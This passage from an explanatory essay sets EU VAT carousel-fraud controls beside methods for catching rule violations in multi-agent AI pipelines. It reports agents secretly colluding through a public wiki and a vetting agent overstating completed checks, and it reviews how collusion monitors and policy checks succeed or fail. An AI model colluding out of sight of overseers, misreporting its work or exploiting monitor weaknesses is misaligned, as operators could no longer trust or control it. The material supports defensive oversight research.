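The same approach suits a pipeline, with agents or their actions as the nodes and messages or handovers as the links. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such detectors. Groups of agents solved puzzles modelled on an escape room, in which one answer is often needed for the next step. The correct result of every action was known in advance, so software could label each failure. The researchers tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by agents built on five models. Almost 20% of the actions were failures.

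They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct action. A detector that guesses at random would score about 0.5.

| Detector | What it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TAM, a network method | Correct actions only | 0.42 |
| DOMINANT, a network method | Correct actions only | 0.70 |
| G-Safeguard, designed for groups of agents | A few labelled failures | 0.80 |
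| G-Safeguard | Full labels | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, without the network | Full labels | 0.88 |

As used in *SAIGuard* (2026), a study of defences for agent groups, TAM looks for agents whose messages fit poorly with those of their neighbours. This may explain its poor score, because in a group with specialised jobs, the messages of an agent that is working properly may also fit poorly.

The winner is the same program that the Bulgarian study used, but here it beat the network methods without using the network. That may be because these failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong calculation, which leave signs in the action itself. Detectors were worst at catching mistakes in choosing which puzzle to solve next, a decision that depends on how all the puzzles fit together. Their average score there was 0.51. They were also slightly worse at detecting a mistake that led to others than a similar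 mistake on its own. Neither result is encouraging for detecting compositional violations, in which no single action is wrong.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole workflow instead of each action. The software represents a run as a network of steps linked by order, delegation and data flow. It learns only from harmless runs, which it sorts into several normal types because a research task and a debate between agents look different even when both go well. It scores a new run by its distance from the nearest normal type and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit that nearly all harmless runs stay under. On three public benchmarks of attacks and ordinary failures, it caught most of the bad runs (high recall) and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

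Whether a 1% false alarm rate is low enough depends on how rare violations are. If a company has 10,000 runs a month and ten of them break a rule, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 110 runs. Its precision is 9%, not much better than the longest Bulgarian list's.

Other systems look for influence spreading between agents. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well each agent's activity predicts what another does next, through messages, shared memory, tools and the way tasks run. Busy but harmless teamwork also increases influence, so the software checks for further signs, such as separate patterns of influence becoming linked. It detected attacks better than the message filters and network detectors the researchers compared it with. But it looks for one agent's corrupted output influencing the others, which doesn't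 happen when an agent makes three $90 purchases.

### A false result from real agents

Network statistics can also mislead, as one incident shows. For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as a message board to pass each other answers to research tasks. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether the coordination was detectable from the edit logs alone. Murtuza took pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and checked whether the two edits in a pair came from different agents more often than chance would predict.

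The first attempt gave a highly significant but worthless result because the program had already removed every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore counted as coordination, and randomly reshuffling the agents' names could not have produced more. After the correction, different agents accounted for 88.55% of 27,162 pairs, which was fewer than expected by chance. The agents mostly made several edits in a row to their own pages. Yet 31.6% of all edits contained the language the agents used to relay information, so coordination was common even though this statistic did not detect it.

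Popular pages can also make agents look as if they are working together when they aren't. Murtuza left eight such pages, including the wiki's front page, out of the corrected test. Putting them back raised the number of pairs to 556,513, because almost every agent that visited the wiki edited them. In a company's pipeline, a shared calendar or database could have the same effect.

### What makes agents harder to search

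The Bulgarian model learned from thousands of firms that officials had already classified. No company has a comparable list of compositional violations. Labels matter a great deal. In Ma and colleagues' test, the best detector scored 0.88 with labels, while the best one without any training examples scored 0.60.

Pipelines also change quickly. Alexopoulos and colleagues could assume that trading relationships in Bulgaria stayed much the same for 23 months, but an operator may replace a model or add a tool every week. In the escape-room tests, one detector's score varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model the agents used. A detector trained on last month's activity may flag an upgrade as suspicious or miss the new model's mistakes. Fraudsters also change their methods, for instance by contra-trading, but they do so to avoid detection, while operators change pipelines for ordinary business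 reasons.

Differences between agents make detection less accurate even within one run. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a monitor for secret collusion in simulated auctions. The monitor scored 0.993 when all the bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. The detector in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) looks for pairs of agents that share more concepts in their internal processing than other pairs do. It relies on honest agents being interchangeable, and its score fell to 0.519 when the agents had different roles, as they do in most business pipelines.

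Tests of these detectors also need the equivalent of an innocent loop. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes groups that only look like colluders, such as agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel or refuse an instruction to collude. Without such cases, a detector could score well by flagging any private conversation.

Some compositional violations leave an unusual pattern. When the vetting agent's session ended early, the trace lacked most of a normal batch's 30 check results, and a comparison with past runs might have caught this even without a rule for it. But the three $90 purchases that exceeded the daily limit look just like three $80 purchases that would stay within it. And if a pipeline has exceeded its limit every day since the company set it up, a detector that learns from past runs will treat the violation as normal.

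## Checking a chain that crosses organisations

Matching records and searching a network both require someone who can read the whole chain's records. When a chain crosses organisations, there may be no such person. In the carousel, the foreign supplier A reports to one country's tax authority, while B, C and D report to another's. If the company in the purchasing example hired an outside firm to vet its suppliers, the log of completed checks would belong to that firm. Organisations may have good reasons to withhold their records, such as tax secrecy or their customers' privacy.

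### What VIES can confirm

The EU has had this problem since it abolished border controls on goods in the early 1990s. Before A sells phones to B without charging VAT, it has to check B's VAT number. It does this through VIES, the VAT Information Exchange System, which sends the request to the database in B's country and returns the answer. Businesses made about 6.3 billion such requests in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Council Regulation (EU) No 904/2010* (2025).

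A positive answer means only that B is registered for VAT, not that it has paid any. B registered properly, so its number is valid on the day A sells it the phones.

VIES also gives tax officials sellers' monthly or quarterly reports of how much they sold VAT-free to customers in other EU countries, but it doesn't include payment records. Officials in B's country can compare A's report of €1,000,000 with B's own return. That would expose a trader that hid its purchases, but not B, which declares everything and keeps the tax.

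In 2015 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, found occasional problems with the reliability of VIES data. In one case, a country reported an incorrect VAT number more than two years and five months late, according to *EU system for fighting tax fraud is not effective enough*. The auditors also found that the information countries exchanged was often inaccurate, incomplete or hard to compare (Public Finance Focus, *Data gaps and weak tools ‘hampering EU VAT fraud fight’*, 2016).

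An official who needs more information than VIES provides can request it from the other country on a standard form. EU countries send each other about 30,000 of these requests a year, and around 30% of the answers take more than 30 days. By then the treasury may have paid D's refund. Countries can also audit a group of companies at the same time and share their findings, but that takes two to three years.

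### Sharing warnings through Eurofisc

Eurofisc, set up in 2010, is a network of anti-fraud officials from all member states. An official who suspects B can warn colleagues in other countries without waiting for them to ask. Most member states also use its Transaction Network Analysis (TNA) software, which collects data on cross-border sales from national databases and searches it for suspicious networks. The Benelux countries began testing the software in 2014, and Eurofisc has used it since May 2019, according to VATCalc's *EU Transaction Network Analysis TNA fights VAT fraud*.

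A warning can lead the tax authority to cancel B's VAT number. The next supplier that checks the number in VIES then finds it invalid and has reason not to sell to B free of VAT, though the ring can still replace B with a new company. Cancellations rose from 495 in 2020 to 2,995 in 2023.

Officials have also detected more suspicious trade since TNA arrived. They identified €4.7 billion of suspicious transactions involving missing traders in 2017 and €12.7 billion in 2023, less than a threefold increase. The European Commission reports an almost tenfold increase in suspicious transactions, from €1.5 billion in 2018 to €14.6 billion in 2023, but 2018 was an unusually low year and the 2023 figure includes €1.9 billion of vehicle fraud, which Eurofisc counts separately.

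These figures are the value of the sales, not the tax lost on them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 904/2010* (2025) calculates that, at a VAT rate of 20%, €12.7 billion of sales carries about €2.5 billion of VAT. Estimated losses to missing traders are €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion a year, so Eurofisc detected roughly 8–20% of the fraud. Nobody knows how much of that money the authorities recovered or kept from being lost.

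The auditors called Eurofisc a promising tool that needed improvement. In 2019 they criticised its work on online sales, where countries had shared 480 warnings in 2018 and received feedback on only one. The Commission replied that this was the first year of that work, and that by 2021 countries were sending several responses to each warning.

Eurofisc still shares little with criminal investigators. In 2023 it exchanged no information with Europol or OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. EPPO, the EU's prosecutor, has to request VAT data from each country separately, and one of its investigations covered 17 countries. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving EPPO and OLAF direct access to the shared data.

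### How Distributed Sentinel checks with the source

VIES gives a reliable answer to a question that doesn't matter much for carousel fraud. Wu and Gong designed a system called Distributed Sentinel that asks a more useful yes-or-no question about AI agents: may this information go where the agent is about to send it? Each department keeps its own records, and a program called a sidecar intercepts every message and tool call of the agent it is attached to. The check has four steps:

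1. When an agent sends a message, its sidecar works out which entries in the department's records the message refers to. A small language model does this from a shortlist of 15 candidates.
2. The sidecar attaches a token to the message. The token contains an identifier for the source entry, its labels, any restrictions on its use and a digital signature that reveals tampering. Anything another agent derives from the message inherits the labels.
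3. Before the receiving agent takes a sensitive action, its own sidecar simulates the action on a copy of its department's records and applies the department's rules.
4. The sidecar then asks the source of each token whether it permits the action. A single "no" blocks it.

In the secret project example, the research agent's note reads "Fixed concurrency bug in Titan authentication module." The research sidecar attaches a token that identifies Titan, labels it as covered by a confidentiality agreement and rules out external audiences. The marketing agent reads the note and drafts an email to customers. Before the email goes out, the marketing sidecar queries the research sidecar to check whether the Titan entry permits an external audience. It doesn't, so the marketing sidecar blocks the email and logs the attempt.

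Wu and Gong say that each query reveals at most one bit, the yes or no, and that the marketing agent never learns why Titan is restricted. But the one-bit limit applies only to the answer. In their example, the token already names Titan and its restriction. Tokens are encrypted, but the marketing sidecar has to read at least the identifier to ask about it. This disclosure is probably acceptable between departments of one company, but less so between competitors.

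### What the scores mean

Distributed Sentinel caught 96% of the violations in Wu and Gong's benchmark of 160 violating and 40 legitimate workflows, and 93% of the workflows it blocked were violations. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.95. F1 fell to 0.53 without the tokens and to 0.62 without the queries between departments.

The check adds 106 milliseconds to each action, 90 to identify the sensitive items and 16 to apply the rules. An agent typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to write its response, so the delay isn't a serious obstacle.

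F1 is a poor measure here because four-fifths of the cases are violations. A system that blocked everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89.

GPT-5.4, judging single actions, scored only 0.85 even though it raised no false alarms.

The number of legitimate workflows blocked is more informative. The recall figures for each type of violation imply that Distributed Sentinel caught 154 violations. With a precision of 0.93, it must also have blocked 11 or 12 of the 40 legitimate workflows, and the published F1 and accuracy fit 11 (27.5%).

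Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 sensitive actions, of which 100 are violations. At these rates, the system would catch 96 of the violations and block about 2,720 of the 9,900 legitimate actions. Only about 3% of its alarms would be right, so reviewers would probably soon stop looking at them closely.

That is likely too pessimistic for ordinary office work, because Wu and Gong chose legitimate cases that resemble violations. They also asked 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers to review 50 of the system's decisions, and the reviewers expected it to block fewer than 2% of legitimate actions. At 2%, about a third of the alarms would be right. But the reviewers were guessing, and none of the decisions they saw was a clear false alarm. Thirty were correct blocks, 10 were correct approvals and 10 were ambiguous.

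The system could also perform worse when agents write freely. In a separate test, it had to identify sensitive data from the agents' own text. Its precision with the small language model fell to 0.883, which implies that it blocked about 20 of the 40 legitimate workflows. With GPT-5.4-mini instead, the number blocked was about 13.

The prototype code in the paper's appendix raises another doubt, because the function that decides whether to block a workflow receives all of the workflow's data flows at once. A sidecar in one department wouldn't normally receive them all. The function also has a special rule for side channels, a limit on cumulative risk and a list of forbidden combinations, such as salaries with personal data. If it produced the published scores, those scores partly measure a central check, which would help explain how the system caught 95% of the side-channel cases.

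### Three purchases in three records

According to Wu and Gong's completeness theorem, separate checks catch everything a central one would, provided that at least one department has recorded each relevant rule and that adding facts to a record can never turn a "block" into an "allow". The theorem fails for totals even when both assumptions hold.

Suppose three departments of a company all have the rule that the company may spend no more than $250 a day. Each department buys $90 of supplies on the same day and records only its own purchase.

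| Record | Total | Over $250? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $90 | No |
| Marketing | $90 | No |
| Sales | $90 | No |
| All three combined | $270 | Yes |

Every department has the rule, and adding purchases can only raise the total. Yet the violation appears only in the combined record.

Tokens don't help, since no purchase derives from another. Even if the sales sidecar queried whether either of the other two departments had spent more than $250, the correct result would be no for both. It would have to query how much each had spent.

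An optional extension in Wu and Gong's paper could be adapted for this. It uses a form of encryption that lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. They use it to count the restricted items in a message, but the same technique could add the three purchases and reveal only the total. But the sales department could subtract its own $90 from that total and learn that the other two departments spent $180 between them. If there were only two departments, each could calculate exactly what the other had spent.

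### A shared record across different agents

The simplest way to check a total is to keep all the purchases in one record. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record across agents built with different software. The system intercepts each action after an agent chooses it but before it takes effect, and converts it to a common format, whether the agent is tapping a button in an app or calling another program.

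In one example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. OpenAgentFlow records the payroll figures when the payroll system returns them. If the same figures appear in the outgoing email, OpenAgentFlow can identify their source without asking the sales agent.

The checking system's fixed rules give no weight to an agent's claims about the source of its data. This is a sensible precaution because agents often overstate the work they have done. The system made the right decision in 19 of 20 tests, which included forged and missing claims about sources.

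OpenAgentFlow first applies explicit rules, such as which tools an agent may use, and then compares the action's content with the values it has recorded. Language models assess only the cases these checks leave open or mark for review. On 300 constructed cases, the system blocked 95.3% of the forbidden actions and 7.8% of the permitted ones. AgentSpec, an existing rule checker, did almost as well when it received the history of each case, blocking 94.2% of the forbidden actions and 8.6% of the permitted ones. This suggests that access to the shared history matters more than the checker's design.

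Chen and colleagues also tested it on 1,220 actions from a public benchmark based on AgentDojo. The last column below shows how many alarms would be right if one action in a hundred were a violation.

| System | Violations caught | Legitimate actions blocked | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel, on its own benchmark | 96% | 27.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B judging every action | 98.6% | 11.4% | 8% |
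| OpenAgentFlow, with Qwen3.8-27B for the hardest cases | 96.6% | 2.0% | 33% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because its legitimate cases were harder by design. The other two rows use the same cases and the same language model. Sending the model only 41% of the actions made it miss slightly more violations but greatly reduced false alarms.

These results are weak evidence about compositional violations, because AgentDojo mostly tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent. Chen and colleagues also ran three chains in which data passed between agents and apps, and OpenAgentFlow blocked the unsafe reuse of data while allowing the safe chain. In live tests on an emulated Android phone, it blocked 82.5% of attacks, a smaller share than in the constructed cases. Chen and colleagues tested leaks and risky actions rather than running totals, although a shared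 record would contain the data needed to apply a rule on totals.

OpenAgentFlow can recognise a phone number that an agent has reformatted, but it may miss a value that someone has deliberately disguised. It has no value to match in a paraphrase such as "improved login security", so Wu and Gong's labels are better suited to paraphrases. OpenAgentFlow also can't check an action that bypasses it, which is a larger problem when the agents belong to different companies.

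### Who could run the check between companies

Wu and Gong tested their system on departments of one invented company, and Chen and colleagues tested theirs under a single operator. To check a chain that crosses companies, someone would have to run the check, and the others would have to agree on what information to give whoever runs it.

Some rules can be checked with very little disclosure. If an outside firm vets the suppliers in the purchasing example, the company needs to know only whether supplier 7 passed all three checks, and the firm can keep the search results, which may contain personal data. But by asking, the company reveals that it is probably about to pay supplier 7. Wu and Gong's privacy analysis doesn't count this disclosure because it covers only the information that goes back to whoever asked. A vetting firm would expect such a question, but a business partner that also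 works for a competitor might learn something valuable from it.

Repeated queries can also reveal more than a single one. If one company can repeatedly ask whether another's spending is above a chosen amount, ten questions are enough to find any whole-dollar figure from 0 to 1,023, because each answer can halve the range. Wu and Gong acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting how often a sidecar can send queries or adding random noise to the answers. However, a limit could delay actions that need checking, and noise could make some answers wrong.

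The company also has to trust the answer. For queries between organisations, Wu and Gong recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that an answer follows from certain records without revealing them. A proof takes about 45 milliseconds to produce and 2 to verify. They suggest it for cases where even a yes or no would reveal too much, but the asker still receives the yes or no. The proof instead helps by preventing the vetting firm from giving an answer that contradicts its own records. But if the firm had logged checks it never made, it could still prove a false "yes". To guard against that, the company would need evidence the firm doesn't control, such as the public registries' own logs of the firm's searches.

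Rules on totals are harder to check because several companies have to contribute figures. A neutral operator could collect them, much as Italy's state platform collects invoices. If it received every message and action, as OpenAgentFlow does, it would hold a lot of confidential business information and be an obvious target for thieves. To check a spending limit, the companies could send it just the buyer, supplier, amount and date. A large customer could run the check instead and make participation a condition of doing business, but its suppliers would then be disclosing their dealings to the company they negotiate prices with.

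Companies could also copy Eurofisc by keeping their own records and sharing warnings about specific cases. This discloses the least information, but it works only once someone is suspicious, and people have little reason to suspect a chain in which every step passed its checks. It also depends on prompt answers. EU tax authorities are often late even though they have a legal duty to cooperate, so private companies would need contracts that set deadlines and state whether an action goes ahead if no answer arrives.

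Partial participation would leave gaps. The European Commission argues that if only some countries cooperated, fraudsters would set up in the one that cooperated least. Ordinary agent pipelines have no fraudster looking for a gap, but answering other companies' queries costs money, so a company that chooses contractors on price could still end up with the ones that share the least information.

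## Changing the rules so that the chain has less to exploit

Matching records, searching the network and sharing warnings are all ways to catch B, the missing trader, before it disappears with €190,000 of VAT. A government can also change who handles that money, so that B never receives it.

### Keeping the tax out of B's hands

Normally the seller charges VAT and pays it to the treasury. Under the reverse charge, the seller receives only the price before VAT. The business customer works out the VAT on its purchase and reports it as tax due, and can usually deduct the same amount in the same return. Baert (2026), in *Targeting VAT fraud*, notes that the reverse charge works only for sales between businesses, since households can't account for VAT themselves.

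If the reverse charge applied to domestic sales of phones, the carousel would look like this.

| Sale | Price (€) | VAT the seller receives | Buyer's entries in its own return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1,000,000 | 0 | Owes 200,000, deducts 200,000 |
| B to C | 950,000 | 0 | Owes 190,000, deducts 190,000 |
| C to D | 960,000 | 0 | Owes 192,000, deducts 192,000 |
| D to A | 1,000,000 | 0 | None in this country |

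D, the exporter, paid no VAT to its supplier, so it has no refund to claim, and the treasury neither gains nor loses money. B bought phones for €1,000,000 and sold them for €950,000. Its €50,000 loss equals the combined profit of C and D, so the money only moves between members of the ring.

The reverse charge also makes the rule easier to check. The treasury should not give back more VAT on a sale than it has received, or R(s) ≤ P(s). On B's sale to C, R used to be in C's return and P in B's payment record. Now both are in C's return, so an officer can check this global rule locally, without finding B.

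Under split payment, the invoice still includes VAT, but the money goes where the seller can't spend it freely. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/784* (2026) describes Italy's version, in which the customer pays the price to the supplier and the VAT to a blocked account of the tax authority. Italy uses it only when the customer is a public body or a company that public bodies control, so it wouldn't cover phone traders. If it did, C would pay €950,000 to B and €190,000 to the treasury, and D would pay €960,000 to C and €192,000 to the treasury. The treasury would then owe refunds of €190,000 to C and €192,000 to D, which together equal what it had received. B could still disappear, but it wouldn't have the €190,000 in VAT to take with it.

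In Poland, the bank splits the payment and puts the VAT in a blocked account that belongs to the supplier. The supplier can generally use the money only to pay VAT, either to the tax authority or to its own suppliers. Splitting the payment is compulsory for bank transfers between businesses in sectors with a record of VAT fraud. B would own the €190,000 but couldn't withdraw it.

### What honest firms pay

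Italy's version is hard on businesses like C. Normally C collects €192,000 of VAT from D, which more than covers the €190,000 it paid B. Under split payment C never receives the €192,000 and has to wait for a refund of the €190,000. Italy took an average of 60 days to pay such refunds in 2024, compared with 74 days for VAT refunds in general. If C borrowed €190,000 at 6% a year, 60 days would cost it about €1,900, almost a fifth of its €10,000 profit. Italy reduces this burden by letting some suppliers set the VAT they are owed against other taxes. The Polish version should be cheaper for C, because it can use the VAT it receives on one sale to pay the VAT on its next purchase.

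The reverse charge doesn't tie up cash in this way, but it complicates the bookkeeping. A wholesaler may need one procedure for phones and another for phone cases. If it charges VAT by mistake on a reverse-charge sale, both parties have to correct their records. Countries also define the affected goods differently, so a firm that trades in several countries has to learn several sets of rules.

The main drawback of the reverse charge for the treasury is losing the protection of collecting VAT in stages. Suppose B is honest and D sells the phones to domestic households for €1,000,000 plus €200,000 of VAT. Under the normal rules, the treasury has already collected €192,000 from B and C, so it loses only €8,000 if D disappears. Under the reverse charge, it has collected nothing and loses the full €200,000. A ring could respond by moving its missing trader to the end of the chain, where customers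 are households and the reverse charge doesn't apply.

A more radical reform would tax the sale from A to B. B would then pay A €200,000 of VAT and collect only €190,000 from C, which would leave it nothing to steal. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the EU considered taxing such sales at the rate of the seller's country, but, as Baert explains, that would have required countries to bring their VAT rates much closer together, and few governments wanted to. In 2017, the Commission proposed that the seller charge the VAT of the customer's country instead. Under either reform, A would collect the €200,000 of tax, so a ring might try to make A the missing trader.

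### Delaying the refund

A treasury could keep collecting VAT as it does now but hold back D's refund until B has paid. In the worked example, D claims in February and B's return isn't due until after the end of March, so an honest exporter in D's position would wait at least two months. Its borrowing costs would be about the same as C's under Italian split payment.

The delay saves money only if the treasury can then refuse to pay. If B defaults but D had no means of knowing about the fraud, D is still entitled to its refund under the *Optigen* judgment. Holding the money gives officials time to investigate D but doesn't recover B's tax. Contra-trading causes a further problem, because the goods behind the refund claim can't be traced back to a missing trader.

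EU law also makes it hard to delay every exporter's refund. In *Garage Molenheide* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted that a country may withhold a refund as a precaution when it has serious grounds to suspect evasion, but the measure must go no further than necessary. Delay therefore seems best suited to claims that already look suspicious, and D's claim in a carousel may not look suspicious.

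### Did fraud fall, or did it move?

Every EU country except Malta applies the reverse charge to at least one category that EU law lists as vulnerable to fraud, according to Sigmalive's *Κομισιόν* (2026). The most common category is carbon allowances, which 22 countries cover. Twenty-four countries told the Commission that the reverse charge had helped them fight fraud.

When a country applies the reverse charge to certain goods, its tax officials can see fraud in those goods fall, but they may not see where it went. *Effects of the Reverse Charge Mechanism on VAT Gaps*, by Bohne, Hines and colleagues (2025), summarises several attempts to measure both the fall and the movement. Stiller and Heinemann (2024) used gaps in trade statistics from 2003 to 2019 and found that the reverse charge eliminated missing trader fraud in the country that introduced it, but that fraud moved to countries without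 it. A country's own figures can therefore overstate the benefit to the EU as a whole.

Estimates of the saving differ by a factor of more than twenty. Bussy and Tassi (2025) compared the trade gaps of affected and unaffected goods around 54 introductions of the reverse charge between 2004 and 2019. They put the reduction in fraud at 0.07–0.21% of VAT revenue. Buettner and Tassi (2023) used German VAT returns to estimate that fraud before the reverse charge had cost around 5% of German VAT revenue. Part of the difference may arise because trade gaps don't reveal a missing trader that reports its purchases.

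Bohne and colleagues used each country's whole VAT gap, so that if fraud moved from phones to laptops, or from wholesalers to retailers, the measure would include the new losses as well as the savings. They compared the 27 EU countries from 2000 to 2020, using the differences in when governments introduced the reverse charge and which goods it covered. They found no significant change in the overall gap, but they did find measurable reductions for industrial crops and, in some versions of the analysis, for construction.

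This doesn't show that the reverse charge failed. Most of the estimates pointed towards a smaller gap, but they were too imprecise to rule out chance. The EU's gap was about 9.1% of expected VAT revenue in 2020. If Bussy and Tassi's highest figure is right, the reverse charge would lower a gap of that size to about 8.9%, a change that ordinary bankruptcies or forecasting errors could easily hide. The study also lacked suitable data on carbon allowances, so it left them out, although most countries apply the reverse charge to them.

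Tassi and Bussy (2025) found no increase in evasion on sales to consumers in Germany, which is some evidence against the fear that retailers would evade more. Finland adopted the reverse charge for construction in 2011. In *Improving VAT Compliance by Switching Who Remits the Tax*, Junttila, Koivisto and Nivala (2024) examined the tax returns of all Finnish firms, and Bohne and colleagues list this study among those that found better compliance. Building work doesn't circulate through carousels, so the reverse charge may also reduce simpler forms of evasion.

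A few years' experience with a much broader reverse charge could have settled more of these questions. From 2019 to 2022, EU law let badly affected countries apply it to all domestic sales above €17,500 between businesses, but only Czechia used the option. This threshold has the same weakness as a $100 limit on single purchases, because B could split its €950,000 sale into 55 invoices of about €17,300 each and keep collecting VAT.

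Governments also have an emergency version for sudden, massive fraud in goods that aren't on the EU's list. A country must describe the fraud and its expected losses. The Commission then has a month to respond, and approval lasts up to nine months. No country has ever used the emergency version. *The implementation and impact of the VAT reverse charge mechanism in the EU* (Monda and Megne, 2026) reports that tax authorities may struggle to gather the evidence quickly enough. It summarises a study by the research organisations CEPS and Ecorys, which recommends keeping the reverse charge available after 2026 and prolonging the emergency version only if it becomes more practical. Both measures expire on 31 December 2026, and in October the Commission proposed extending them until 30 June 2030, the day before digital reporting of cross-border sales begins.

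The main estimate for split payment comes from Italy's tax agency, which calculates that the treasury receives an extra €4.6 billion a year. The agency started with the VAT that public bodies now pay directly, then subtracted the fall in what their suppliers pay and the rise in the suppliers' refunds and offsets. The result is more than double the finance ministry's estimate for electronic invoicing, but it has no comparison group, and Italy submitted it to support a request to keep the system. It also concerns suppliers to the state that kept the VAT they charged, not carousel fraud.

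Italy's argument for having both measures is more convincing than its figure. Electronic invoicing helps officials discover that a supplier hasn't paid the tax, but by then the supplier may have no money left. Split payment collects the tax before that can happen. Italy had repeatedly promised to give up split payment once its other controls were working, but the European Commission still proposed extending it until June 2029. The Commission described this extension as the last, and LookupTax, a tax compliance website, reports that the Council has approved it.

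### Approvals that can't release the money

The purchasing pipeline has a similar weakness. Its vetting agent signs off on ten suppliers in advance, and that signature is enough to release €300,000 even though the agent has finished only four sets of checks.

A company could copy the reverse charge by making the payment agent vet each supplier itself, so that the payment and the vetting appear in the same record. But this would give one agent two duties, which Clark and Wilson warn against in their model of business security, and an agent that overstates its work would then be vouching for its own payments. A safer arrangement, based on split payment, would send the registries' results straight to the payment gate, which would release payments based on those results rather than on the vetting agent's report. The company could also hold each payment until all three checks are complete. The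 wait matters little when payments go out at the end of the day anyway, but it matters more when a supplier won't ship until it is paid.

In the last two arrangements, an agent's judgement alone can't authorise an irreversible action. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on a pipeline in which a supervisor passes a task to a researcher, a validator reviews it and an executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The researcher and the validator used the open model Gemma 4, and the supervisor was ordinary software. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 unsafe.

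The executor could apply two checks before acting. One required a signed token, an approval valid only once and for a particular task. The other looked up the proposed action in a separate policy, regardless of whether the validator had approved it. The researchers then replaced the validator with a program that approved everything and had the secret key for signing tokens.

| Checks before the action | Unsafe tasks carried out |
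|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token made no difference because the attacker could sign a valid one. A signature shows whose key was used to approve an action, but not whether the policy allows it. Tokens may still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, but the experiment didn't test that.

The zeros show that a correct policy can contain a corrupted reviewer, but they don't show that a company will find it easy to write one. The policy in the main test contained the correct answer for every task, so it was bound to block the unsafe ones. Safin and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on the full system with a handwritten list of permitted actions and got the same result. But the same team wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the correct answers on all 60. The comparison in the table also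 comes from a single run of the tasks with one model.

Another attack planted a false approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. No unsafe task got through, even without the executor's checks, but the validator also blocked about half of the safe tasks. Adding an agent that removed such claims before the validator read them cut that share to 7.4%. The validator then approved about one in 24 of the unsafe tasks, and the policy check stopped them. A separate check can thus let a company make its reviewer less strict without making the pipeline less safe.

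All of this concerns a compromised agent, not a chain whose members all comply. The handwritten policy received only the proposed action and the data it would touch, so it too was a local check. Such a policy would allow each of three $90 purchases. It would also allow payments to new suppliers totalling €300,000 in one day, even if a daily total over €250,000 needs a director's approval. Even a check that is independent of the agents would need the day's total to catch those violations.

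### When a trader should have known

Changing the rules doesn't remove every opportunity for fraud, so courts still have to decide who bears the loss when B disappears. In *Optigen*, the court held that an innocent trader keeps its deduction, because a sale counts as a sale if it has the objective features of one, whatever another trader in the chain intended. The British authorities had argued that a carousel has no real economic purpose and that all its sales, including those of innocent participants, therefore fall outside the VAT system.

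Six months later, in *Kittel* (2006), the same court considered Belgian cases about whether a buyer loses its deduction if national law treats the purchase contract as void because of the seller's fraud. The court held that an innocent buyer keeps the deduction. But a buyer that knew, or should have known, that its purchase was connected with VAT fraud loses it, even if the buyer made no profit from the fraud. The court regarded such a buyer as helping the fraudsters.

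If D should have known about the fraud, the treasury can refuse D's refund of €192,000. It then ends ahead by the €2,000 that C paid, instead of €190,000 behind. If C should have known as well, C loses its deduction of €190,000, and the treasury ends €192,000 ahead. The court accepts that the treasury can collect more than it lost. In *Finanzamt M* (2022), it ruled that a buyer who should have known loses the whole deduction even if the fraudster evaded only part of the tax.

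The obvious objection is that some of the buffers that bear the burden are honest. C can't see B's tax record or bank account. Baert describes compliant firms that face refused deductions, legal bills and long audits, and spend heavily on investigating their trading partners. A small wholesaler might reasonably decide to buy only from large, familiar suppliers, which would protect it but hurt honest newcomers.

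Later judgments partly address this. In *Mahagében and Dávid* (2012), the EU court put the burden of proof on the tax authority and said that it can't routinely require buyers to check whether their suppliers have declared and paid their VAT. A buyer may have to make enquiries only if there are signs that something is wrong. The English Court of Appeal similarly held in *Mobilx* (2010) that a trader should have known about fraud if it was the only reasonable explanation for the deal, but not if there was merely a risk of it. In *Aquila Part Prod Com* (2022), the EU court held that an authority can't refuse a deduction just by showing that the goods went round in a circle.

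The rule also gives a buyer a reason to care whether its supplier passes the tax on to the government. Keen and Smith observed that a buyer normally has no such reason. After *Kittel*, a buyer that accepts an implausibly good offer without question risks losing its deduction. This seems a reasonable trade-off, provided that courts keep the test narrow. But the rule is a poor substitute for the reverse charge, under which C never pays VAT to B and so can't lose money by trusting B. Under *Kittel*, even a firm that wins its case may have waited years for its refund.

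### "Should have known" for a company with one agent

Suppose a company hires an outside firm to vet its ten suppliers and uses its own agent to forward the results for payment. By analogy with *Mahagében*, the company wouldn't have to inspect the firm's logs every time. But suppose the company sends the list at 9:00 and receives a signed statement at 9:02 that all ten suppliers have passed. If vetting normally takes three minutes per supplier, the work should have taken half an hour. A careful clerk would ask how the firm had done it so quickly, and the agent could ask too, because it has both times.

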